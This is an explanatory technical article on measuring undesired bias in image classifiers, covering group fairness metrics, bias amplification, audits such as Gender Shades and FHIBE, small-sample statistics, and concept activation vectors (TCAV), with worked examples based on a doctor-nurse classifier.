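# Measuring undesired bias in image classifiers with concept-based and causal methods

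## What counts as undesired bias in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes: doctor or nurse, benign mole or melanoma, smiling or not smiling. Most are neural networks, which engineers train on labelled pictures by adjusting internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels. Training doesn't specify which properties of a picture the network should use, so any property that goes along with the label in the training pictures can end up affecting the output, whether it is a person's sex, the scenery or a ruler lying next to a mole. People call the classifier biased when its output depends on a property that ought not to matter. But the word "biased" covers several faults, and a method that measures one can miss the others.

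*Grad-CAM* (2016), which presents a technique for drawing heat maps of the image regions that contribute to a prediction, describes a classifier trained to sort photographs of hospital staff into doctors and nurses. The training photographs were the top 250 search-engine results for each job. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor photographs and women in 93% of the nurse photographs, and the network learned to rely on faces and hairstyles. Recent papers still study bias related to occupations. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) audits vision-language models, which match pictures with text, over a list of healthcare roles, and *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces gender bias in such models' answers to questions about occupations.

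### From photograph to decision

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each pixel. The network passes these numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer uses its own weights to combine the numbers it receives into a new list, called the layer's activation for that image. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) write the classifier as f = h ∘ g, where g turns the image x into its activation a = g(x) at a chosen layer and h turns that activation into one score per class. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

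A classifier with only two classes needs only one score. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, examined a smile detector that gives a score from 0 to 1 and outputs "smiling" when the score is at least 0.5. Because the label shows only which side of the threshold the score falls on, an attribute can have a large effect on the scores without changing any labels, or a small effect that does change them. For example, if longer hair lowers a doctor classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.80, the label stays the same under that threshold, but a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 changes it.

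Several of the measures of bias use gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes. Write s(a) for the doctor score as a function of the activation a. Its gradient ∇s(a) contains one number for each entry of a, namely the rate at which the score rises when that entry rises slightly and the weights stay fixed. For a small step of size ε in a direction v,

s(a + εv) ≈ s(a) + ε ∇s(a) · v.

If ∇s(a) · v is positive, moving the activation slightly along v raises the doctor score for this photograph. If v separates photographs of men from photographs of women, the sign of the product gives a hint about how gender affects the score. It is only a hint because the slope is accurate only near a, and replacing a man with a woman is not a small change. The shifted activation also may not correspond to any possible photograph.

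### Three things called bias

"Bias" can mean a correlation in the training data, such as most of the doctors being men. It can mean reliance, where the doctor score would change if the person's gender changed and all else stayed the same. It can also mean a group gap, such as a higher error rate on women who are doctors than on men who are doctors. All three occurred in the search-engine case, but skewed data do not always cause reliance, and reliance does not always cause a group gap.

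A classifier trained on gender-imbalanced data may not learn to use gender. Suppose every doctor in the training photographs wears a white coat and every nurse wears blue scrubs, while most of the doctors are men. Clothing predicts the job perfectly and gender predicts it only roughly, so the network may learn clothing alone. If it does, then on an audit set with equal numbers of men and women in each job, it would have the same error rate for both, and changing a person's gender would not change its prediction.

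Whether a network relies on a correlation depends on more than the correlation's strength. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, they drew images containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the class, and made the circle more available by enlarging it. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured the circle even when the square's colour indicated the class more reliably. A weak correlation can therefore cause more bias than a strong one if its feature is easier to extract.

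The medical experiments of Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, also support this. For each of eleven combinations of a medical image collection and a patient attribute, they relabelled a random quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, then compared the resulting models with models trained on the correct labels. The effect depended on how well a separate classifier could recognise the group from the image, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sex was hard to recognise from photographs of the retina (0.64) and easy to recognise from chest X-rays (0.98 or more). Below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy, though this does not prove there was no loss. As the groups became easier to recognise, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy. The mechanism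 is clear enough, since a network that cannot distinguish the groups cannot treat them differently. Similarly, a network would have little information about gender to use in images of doctors and nurses wearing surgical masks, caps and gowns.

Reliance can also arise where gender and job are uncorrelated. For example, half of the doctors and half of the nurses in the training photographs might be men, but on hospital wards the doctors are mostly men and the nurses mostly women, while in consulting rooms the pattern is reversed. Gender alone then doesn't predict the job, but gender and setting together predict it fairly well, and a network could learn to use both. That network would rely heavily on gender in every photograph. Yet if the two settings are equally common, it would make mistakes equally often on men and women, and the group gap over the whole audit set would be zero.

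That case is invented, but balancing data has also fallen short in practice. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) subsampled imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled by activity, until men and women appeared equally often with every activity. They then trained a second network to guess the person's gender. It was right 54% of the time from the true activity labels, close to chance, but 75% of the time from the activity classifier's outputs, down only slightly from 77% without balancing. They suspect that features nobody had labelled are responsible. If children often appear in cooking scenes, and more often with women than with men, a network that associates children with cooking will label too many women as cooking. Its outputs would carry information about gender even if people's own appearance had no effect, so the result does not establish that the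 classifier relies on their appearance.

A classifier's error rates can differ between groups even if its training set isn't skewed and it doesn't rely on the group attribute. If the women in the audit photographs stand in dimmer light, a classifier that uses only clothing will make more mistakes on them. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) investigated a gap of this sort in a commercial service that labels faces as male or female. The service correctly classified 82.5% of dark-skinned women and between 98.5% and 99.5% of people in each of the other three combinations of skin type and gender. To test whether skin tone was the cause, the researchers lightened the skin in the dark-skinned women's photographs and left the rest of each face unchanged. Of 212 women, only five or nine, depending on the recolouring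 method, were correctly classified after lightening but not before. One method produced a small average shift in score that was distinguishable from zero, so skin tone may have some effect, but one far too small to explain the gap. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in lip, eye and cheek structure.

Which group a classifier does worse on can depend on which errors one counts. Denton and colleagues' smile detector had nearly the same accuracy on faces labelled male (88.4%) as on the others (90.0%). But it missed smiles more often on male faces (11.2% against 5.0%) and falsely detected smiles less often on them (11.9% against 16.5%).

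### Shortcuts, and when they are a fault

A classifier's reliance on an unintended property often goes unnoticed because the classifier still does well on standard tests. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on such tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new images with the same layout but could only guess when the layout changed. Tests on images with the original layout could not have revealed the problem, because a rule based on shape and a rule based on position give the same answers for those images. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating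 Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, observed that a doctor-nurse model can similarly pass its tests while relying on gender if the test photographs share the gender skew of the training photographs.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, note that separate communities study models that depend on the wrong signal under different names, including shortcut learning, the Clever Hans effect, simplicity bias and distributional robustness. A spurious attribute correlates with the class label but is not part of what defines the class. A protected attribute is a characteristic of people, such as sex, age or skin tone, on which a decision should not depend. For the doctor-nurse classifier, gender is both. The room behind the person is spurious but not protected, and so are the glasses that a model might take as a sign of a doctor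 in Tong and Kagal's example.

Measurements can show that a network relies on a feature, but whether that reliance is undesired is a judgement about the task. A smile detector's score should change when the shape of the mouth changes, but not when a beard appears. If both edits moved the score by 0.2, the measurements would be the same, and only someone who knows what a smile is could tell that the response to the beard is a fault.

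In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but machine learning researchers rarely use this definition. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in 12. Far more often, researchers objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80), or relied on a cue that a human would not use (53). Some papers gave several reasons.

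These reasons can conflict. In a country where most doctors are men, gender will still help predict the job in new photographs, so the objection from new data doesn't apply. The objection from harm still does, because the classifier labels some women doctors with lower-ranking jobs. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of spurious backgrounds, notes that people also use context, and counts a spurious feature as harmful when it can trigger a class without the object present. That standard seems too lenient for decisions about people, since it would excuse a network in which gender affects only close cases.

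Jones and Glocker argue that every bias metric relies on assumptions about the causal structure of the data, including an ethical assumption about which causal pathways are fair. They would have an expert in the field examine each pathway and decide whether it is fair. A measurement of how much a classifier relies on a feature is therefore evidence of undesired bias only after someone has stated and defended what the classifier was supposed to use, though this does not make the measurement arbitrary.

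### Three recurring datasets

Much of the evidence on measuring bias comes from three image collections in which the troublesome correlation is known.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, with 40 attributes marked present or absent. The usual task is to tell blond from dark hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, counted 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. Their standard network reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender. The test images include only 180 blond men, as Vitry and colleagues note, so an accuracy near 41% on 180 images has a standard error of almost four percentage points. The labels also need caution because many force a continuous or subjective property into yes or no. Denton and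 colleagues declined to edit faces along the "Male" label because the label implies that gender is binary and visible at a glance.

Sagawa and colleagues made the artificial Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another, placing 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. The test set breaks the correlation by dividing each kind of bird equally between the backgrounds. On this test set, the standard network's accuracy was 60.0% in the worst group, against an average of 97.3% when the groups are weighted as in training. The dataset is convenient because its makers know exactly what they put in. As Bell and Wang point out, its design also relies on the judgement that the background is irrelevant to identifying a bird, though a birdwatcher might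 disagree.

The third collection consists of skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), and its correlation was not introduced deliberately. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports 17,881 benign and 2,513 malignant cases in a widely used selection. Coloured patches are attached to the skin in 8,349 of the benign cases and in none of the malignant ones, so a network can learn that a patch means no cancer. Malignant lesions with a patch would expose this error, but the selection contains none, so no error rate can be computed for that group. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) had to create the group by adding patches to malignant images.

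Rulers are a problem too. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) describes networks that exploited them. Doctors tend to lay a ruler beside a lesion they think is cancerous, and by a rough count, 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones contained some sort of measuring tool. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) removed all information about the lesion from the images. A model trained on what was left still scored above a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance.

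### Four kinds of measurement

Researchers have used four kinds of measurement, each of which tests something different about the doctor-nurse classifier. Group metrics show how unequal the results are by comparing the classifier's predictions and errors on men and on women. They require group labels but no access to the network's interior. Concept scores use activations and gradients to measure whether the doctor score rises as the activation moves towards a concept such as "man". Causal effects measure reliance on gender directly, as how much the output would change if the person's gender changed and everything gender does not cause stayed fixed. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) estimates such an effect by generating an altered version of each photograph and recording how often, and in which direction, the decision flips. Studies of human detection test whether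 a person who sees the classifier's explanations, such as heat maps, notices that gender plays a part.

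## Fairness metrics computed from predictions and labels

An auditor computes group metrics from three facts about each image in the audit set: the true label Y, the classifier's prediction Ŷ and the group G of the person shown. The metrics differ in which of these facts they use, and the same classifier can look fair by one metric and badly biased by another.

### One table, several gaps

In an invented example, an auditor runs the doctor-nurse classifier on 500 photographs of men (group A) and 500 of women (group B), and treats "doctor" as the positive label. Half of the men and a fifth of the women are doctors.

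| | Group A (men) | Group B (women) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors labelled "doctor" (true-positive rate) | 225 of 250 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Nurses labelled "doctor" (false-positive rate) | 25 of 250 (10%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Everyone labelled "doctor" | 250 of 500 (50%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| Correct labels | 450 of 500 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |

The accuracies are equal, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would find nothing wrong.

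The demographic parity gap is the difference in how often each group receives the positive label:

|P(Ŷ=1 | G=A) − P(Ŷ=1 | G=B)| = |0.50 − 0.18| = 0.32.

This formula leaves out the true labels. Since more of the men are doctors, a classifier that made no mistakes would still have a parity gap of 30 points. Conversely, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a system can achieve parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. They think this could easily happen when one group has little training data.

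Hardt and colleagues proposed two conditions that hold the true label fixed. Equal opportunity requires the same true-positive rate in both groups, and the equal opportunity gap is the amount by which a classifier falls short:

|P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, G=A) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, G=B)| = |0.90 − 0.70| = 0.20.

Equalized odds requires the false-positive rates to match as well. A perfect classifier satisfies both conditions. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, turn equalized odds into a single number, the largest gap over all true labels y and predictions y′:

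max over y, y′ of |P(Ŷ=y′ | Y=y, G=A) − P(Ŷ=y′ | Y=y, G=B)|.

With two classes, this is the larger of the true-positive gap (20 points here) and the false-positive gap (5 points), so the equalized odds disparity is 20 points. Jung and colleagues measured this disparity between the sexes for two ordinary classifiers. One detected blond hair in CelebA with 95.5% accuracy and a disparity of 47.1 points. The other detected smiles in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news and celebrity photographs, with 90.9% accuracy and a disparity of 7.7 points.

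Worst-group accuracy, which Sagawa and colleagues reported for CelebA and Waterbirds, is a level of performance instead of a difference:

min over y, g of P(Ŷ=y | Y=y, G=g) = min(0.90, 0.90, 0.70, 0.95) = 0.70.

The gap between groups can change while worst-group accuracy stays the same. If the classifier began to miss 30% of the male doctors too, the equal opportunity gap would close, but the classifier would still miss as many female doctors as before, and worst-group accuracy would stay at 70%.

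### Bias amplification

The measures so far compare one group with another. Bias amplification compares the model's predictions with its training data, to find out whether the model has strengthened a correlation that was already there. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the measure. For each activity o they computed b(o, g), the share of its pictures in which the person has gender g. In the imSitu training photographs women were 66% of the people cooking. In a trained model's predictions they were 84%. The mean amplification is

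(1/|O|) Σ [b_predicted(o, g) − b_training(o, g)],

where |O| is the number of activities and the sum covers the pairs in which gender g has more than an equal share of activity o. The average on imSitu was 0.050, and it was 0.072 for activities in which one gender's training share exceeded 0.7.

This formula for bias amplification can give the wrong sign. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) tests it on COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes with labelled objects, in which about 71% of the people are men. Men were 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the formula treated ovens as a male object, even though men were less common there than in the collection as a whole. In the model's predictions, men's share fell to 46%. The model had strengthened the dataset's association between women and ovens, but the formula recorded a decrease in bias.

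The formula also mixes two kinds of error, because the models predicted both the object and the person's gender. Men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70% to 83% because the model predicted "man" too often when a keyboard was present. Although the rise looks like a stereotype about men and technology, the model predicted keyboards too seldom on pictures of men (0.20% of the time, against a true 0.32%). When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the gender threshold so that the model predicted the right overall share of men, mean amplification on COCO fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

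Their replacement has a separate value for each direction. For the effect of group on label, one takes the change in each group's positive rate,

Δ = P(Ŷ=1 | G=g) − P(Y=1 | G=g),

counts it as positive if it strengthens the existing association and negative if it weakens it, and averages over groups and labels. As a check, they masked the people in the pictures, which removes most of the information about gender. The 2017 measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, while the new one fell from 0.001 to −0.005.

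In the doctor-nurse example, if the training data had the same proportions as the audit set, the men's positive rate stays at 50% and the women's falls from 20% to 18%. The amplification is only one percentage point, the average of zero and two. The classifier mislabels 30 female doctors as nurses, but it also mislabels 20 female nurses as doctors, so most of these errors cancel out in the positive rate. Amplification also uses the training correlation as the standard of correctness, which is why Wang and Russakovsky consider it less suitable for decisions that allocate resources.

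Other researchers measure amplification by how well a second network can guess gender from the model's predictions, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues did with their balanced version of imSitu. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) still use this method in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*. They then subtract how well the second network can guess gender from the true activity labels, after randomly corrupting those labels until they are as inaccurate as the model's predictions. The difference was 8.7 points for a network trained on features from CLIP, a vision-language model, and 7.1 points for CLIP with no further training. Tong and colleagues prefer this measure to gaps in accuracy because it reflects what a model has learned and not only how often it is right. The measure has no direction, but *DPA* (2024) adds one by training one predictor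 to guess the task label from the attribute and another to guess the attribute from the task label.

### Two classifiers with the same results

Classifiers that work in different ways could produce the counts in the invented table. One such classifier lowers the doctor score whenever the person looks like a woman. It therefore labels fewer women "doctor", whether they are doctors or nurses, so both rates are lower for women than for men.

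Another classifier ignores gender but works badly on dark photographs. In bright photographs, it finds every doctor and mislabels one nurse in eight. In dark ones, it finds half of the doctors and mislabels no nurses. Suppose 20% of the men's photographs and 60% of the women's are dark, among doctors and nurses alike. Of the 100 female doctors, the classifier finds all 40 in bright photographs and 30 of the 60 in dark ones, for a total of 70. Of the 250 male doctors, it finds all 200 in bright photographs and 25 of the 50 in dark ones, for a total of 225. It also mislabels 25 of the 200 male nurses and 20 of the 160 female nurses in bright photographs. These totals are the same as the previous classifier's.

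Every metric above except the leakage-based ones depends only on these counts, so the two classifiers get identical scores. The leakage-based metrics can't distinguish them either, because their second network receives only predictions and labels. Yet changing a person's gender would affect only the first classifier, while better lighting would help only the second.

Hardt and colleagues proved that this limitation is general. They call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the true outcome, the protected attribute and the prediction or score, and they constructed two situations that no oblivious test can distinguish. In both, the attribute G is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome Y is +1 or −1. In the first situation, Y depends on G, and a feature X₂ equals Y plus random noise. The most accurate score is X₂ + G, which adds a bonus or penalty for group membership. In the second,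 a feature X₃, such as income, depends on G, and Y depends on X₃ alone. The most accurate score is X₃, with no adjustment for group membership. With suitable probabilities, the joint distribution of attribute, outcome and score is the same in both situations. Someone who also saw the features still could not tell the two situations apart unless they also knew what the features meant or how they caused one another.

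Both classifiers have the same effect on the people in the photographs, even though their mechanisms differ. A hospital that used either one to decide who may open the drugs cabinet would lock out 30% of its female doctors and 10% of its male ones. A metric that measured only reliance on gender would be zero for the classifier that fails in the dark, and would miss this harm. Group metrics detect it, and auditors can compute them even for commercial products whose makers do not disclose how they work.

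### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known audit of commercial products by group metrics. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government face benchmark, so they collected a new set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers combined the three lightest types into one group and the three darkest into another.

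| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which is the share of people given a label who truly have it. Its totals add up only if the figures are instead the share of each group that the service mislabelled.)

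Darker women were 21% of the portraits but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. The overall error rates, between 6.3% and 12.1%, largely hid this disparity. Separate comparisons by gender and by skin type would have revealed it only partly, since Face++ did very well on darker men.

Because the African portraits tended to be lower quality, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose 437 portraits were sharp and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else, so image quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The cause is not necessarily skin tone, however. The researchers suggested that face shape or styles of presenting gender might be responsible, and a later skin-lightening experiment by Muthukumar and colleagues supported that suggestion. The figures describe products sold in 2017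 and can't be used to judge what the same companies sell now.

### Small groups

A measured gap is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of images in the smallest cell of the table. If a classifier is right on a share p of n images, the Wilson score formula gives a 95% confidence interval for its true rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

In the invented example, the true-positive rate for the 100 female doctors is 70%, with an interval of 60% to 78%. Combining this with the interval for the men puts the gap between about 11 and 30 points. If the audit set had contained only ten female doctors and the classifier had found seven, the interval for their rate would be 40% to 89%, and the gap could be anywhere from almost zero to about 50 points.

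The same caution applies to the low error rates in Gender Shades. The South African portraits include only about 27 lighter women, and a service that makes no mistakes on 27 people could still have a true error rate of 12%. Chance cannot explain IBM's high error rate on darker women, which was measured on roughly 271 people and has an interval of 29% to 41%.

Groups shrink quickly when auditors combine attributes. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that one cannot simply treat every combination as a new group, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 groups, so an audit set of 10,000 images has fewer than ten images per group on average.

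When an audit covers many small groups, at least one is also likely to score poorly by chance. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the positives in each of twenty groups, and the audit set has ten positives from each. The chance that at least one group scores 70% or lower is 77%. An auditor who reports only the worst group would usually report a gap of 20 points or more where none exists. Worst-group accuracy and the largest-gap form of equalized odds are both prone to this error because each depends on extreme values.

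Several recent tools address sampling noise in small groups. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, lets the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. It computes Wilson intervals for accuracy and sensitivity, and for other metrics it can use the bootstrap, which recalculates the metric on many random resamples of the audit images. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a gap that sampling noise cannot plausibly explain. About 11 points of the 20-point gap in the worked example would count, but almost none would if there were ten female doctors. This prevents false alarms, but a group that the classifier treats badly may score near zero because few of its members are in the audit set. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that auditors who ignore uncertainty mistake random variation for bias and also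 overlook small but real gaps in large groups.

Confidence intervals of this kind account only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. Wang and Russakovsky note that retraining a model from a different random starting point barely changes its accuracy but can noticeably change its fairness metrics. Comparing two training methods therefore requires several training runs of each, although auditing one finished model does not.

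### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Group metrics also depend on attribute labels, which usually come from unreliable sources. Zhao and colleagues assigned gender labels to COCO images based on whether a caption mentioned a man or a woman. In many other datasets, annotators guessed people's gender or race from their photographs. If the guesses are wrong at random, each labeled group contains a mix of the true groups, so the measured gap between them shrinks.

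*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 image collections used for fairness tests. Most came from the web, only four mentioned consent, and the creators of seven had withdrawn them. The paper also introduces Sony AI's own benchmark, FHIBE, which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. These people gave consent, received payment, reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, and can withdraw their pictures at any time. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, from which it selected the final set, and about $450,000 more for checking, legal work and a data platform. Payment also gave people a reason to submit photographs of somebody else, and the team removed 3,848 suspicious images.

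Even FHIBE has few or no images for many combinations of attributes. Its six pronoun categories, five age groups, twenty ancestry regions and six skin types allow 3,600 combinations. The dataset includes 1,234 of them, with a median of nine images each.

Xiang and colleagues therefore compare only groups with at least ten people. They give each image a performance score and test every pair of groups with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group's scores tend to be higher than another's. They then apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance by the number of pairs. Among the pairs that pass, they report the disparity

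D = 1 − (median score of the worst group) / (median score of the best group).

A hundred groups form 4,950 pairs, so the correction requires a p-value of about 0.00001 for a difference to count as significant. This protects against the chance extremes described above but misses moderate gaps.

The groups with the best and worst results varied by model, so an audit of one model is weak evidence of which groups another will fail. The face detector RetinaFace did best on people of Asian ancestry with the lightest skin type who use "she", and worst on people of African ancestry with the second-lightest type who use "he". Another detector, MTCNN, did best on people of African ancestry with the second-lightest type who use "she", and worst on people of European ancestry with a medium-dark type who use "he".

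FHIBE also has labels for hair, pose, lighting and camera, so auditors can check which of these are associated with a gap in accuracy between groups. RetinaFace's lower accuracy on people who use "he" was partly due to baldness. Three face-verification models, which judge whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she", which Xiang and colleagues traced to more varied hairstyles. A developer who saw only the gap between groups might have collected more photographs of women, when the models needed training on photographs of the same person with different hairstyles.

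These extra labels matter because a group gap depends on both the classifier and the audit set. The invented classifier that fails in the dark would show no gap if the women were photographed in the same light as the men, so that 20% of their pictures were dark. Its true-positive rate for women would rise from 70% to 90% without any change to the classifier. Real audit sets can also differ between groups in ways that affect the gap. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports that hair length was correlated with skin colour in the Gender Shades portraits, and argues for experiments with generated faces instead.

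Two benchmarks can give opposite results about which group is worse off. Xiang and colleagues tested models that detect people in pictures and found higher accuracy for darker skin on FHIBE and for lighter skin on FACET, another fairness benchmark. Accuracy depended partly on how much of the body was visible. When they examined one detector only on FHIBE images that showed most of the body, the differences between skin tones were no longer statistically significant. The smaller sample may partly explain this, but body visibility is at least a plausible reason for the conflicting results. People in FHIBE also tend to stand close to the camera and near the centre of the frame, and many models did better on it than on pictures from the web. Error rates on FHIBE may therefore be lower than the same models' error rates in ordinary use.

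## Scoring a named concept with concept activation vectors

Group metrics cannot distinguish a doctor-nurse classifier that uses gender from one that fails on dark photographs. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) also uses the network's internal activations. An auditor chooses a concept, such as "woman", and supplies photographs that show it. TCAV then measures the share of doctor photographs whose doctor score rises when the activation moves slightly towards the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which needs no retraining and works even if the concept is not one of the network's classes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains TCAV with the same concept and class.

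### From example photographs to a score

The auditor needs three sets of images: some that show the concept, some comparison images (usually random photographs), and photographs of the class under study. The first two sets serve only to find a direction. The auditor runs them through the network, records the activation a = g(x) of each at a chosen layer, and fits a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. This means finding a vector v and a number b such that, as far as possible,

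a · v + b > 0 for concept images and a · v + b ≤ 0 for comparison images.

These classifiers rarely separate the two sets perfectly, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives their usual accuracy as 80% to 95%. The vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points to the concept's side. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept activation vector (CAV), written v_C.

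The auditor then turns to the photographs of class k. Let s_k be the score for that class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The sensitivity of photograph x to concept C is the slope of s_k in the direction of the CAV:

S(x) = ∇s_k(g(x)) · v_C.

If X_k is the set of photographs of class k, the TCAV score is the share with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = |{x in X_k : S(x) > 0}| / |X_k|.

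Suppose a layer's activation has two entries. Three photographs of women have activations (0, −2), (2, 0) and (4, 2), and three comparison photographs have (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The line a₁ − a₂ = 1 separates the two sets with the widest possible margin, so the CAV is (1, −1)/√2, or about (0.71, −0.71). The auditor then takes five photographs of doctors and computes the dot product of each photograph's gradient with the CAV.

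| Doctor photograph | Gradient of the doctor score | Sensitivity to "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 1) | −1.41 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | −0.71 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | −0.35 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 0.71 |
| 5 | (−1, 0) | −0.71 |

Only photograph 4 has a positive sensitivity, so the TCAV score is 0.2. For most of these doctors, a small step towards "woman" lowers the doctor score.

Any two sets of images will yield a CAV, even two random ones, so a single score could be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh random comparison images, typically 500 times, and apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores. With R runs, mean score m and standard deviation d, the test statistic is

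t = (m − 0.5) / (d/√R).

The method keeps a concept only if a statistical test rejects a mean score of 0.5. The test uses half the usual significance threshold to correct for testing two hypotheses. In GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into everyday categories, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras at one layer but was removed because it failed the test. Nicolson and colleagues describe a version of the test that compares the concept's scores with those of random vectors.

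A small effect can pass the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a mean of 0.53 over 500 runs gives t = 3.4, which is highly significant, although 0.53 is barely different from neutral. The runs also reuse the same concept images, so the test can't detect a fault in those images.

### What the score leaves out

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, not its size. If photograph 4 in the example had a sensitivity of 10 instead of 0.71, the average sensitivity would rise from −0.49 to 1.36, but the TCAV score would still be 0.2. Dividing every sensitivity by a million would not change it either. A concept can therefore have a TCAV score of 0.95 even if its effect on the doctor score is negligible in nearly every photograph. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for size, and an auditor who has computed the sensitivities can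 easily report their average.

A score of about 0.5 is supposed to mean that the concept has no consistent influence, but it can also result from strong influences in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the network was trained on data in which doctors are mostly men on hospital wards and mostly women in consulting rooms. A step towards "woman" would lower the doctor score on the wards and raise it in the consulting rooms. With equal numbers of doctors in each setting, the TCAV score would be 0.5, and the concept would fail the significance test even though the network relies on it in every photograph. Computing the score separately for each setting would reveal this reliance, but the auditor would have to think of doing so.

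A sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive, so a concept whose direction has no effect on the class score gets a TCAV score of 0, the same as a concept that always lowers the class score.

### Comparing "men" with "women"

An auditor can use TCAV to measure bias by comparing the scores of two concepts for one class. If "man" scored 0.9 for doctors and "woman" scored 0.3, that would suggest the network associates doctors with men. However, the comparison can fail if the auditor fits each CAV against random photographs. Most random photographs show objects and scenery, so both CAVs partly encode the presence of a person, which may itself raise the doctor score. Suppose that, for every doctor image, the presence of a person adds 1.0 to the sensitivity, while "man" adds 0.4 and "woman" subtracts 0.4. The sensitivities are then 1.4 and 0.6. Both are positive, so both concepts score 1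 even though the network favours men.

Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs avoid this by training the linear classifier to separate one concept from the other, so features that photographs of men and women share no longer help it. Swapping the two sets reverses the vector, so the two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. A score of 0.2 for "woman" against "man" then implies 0.8 for "man" against "woman", and reporting both adds no evidence.

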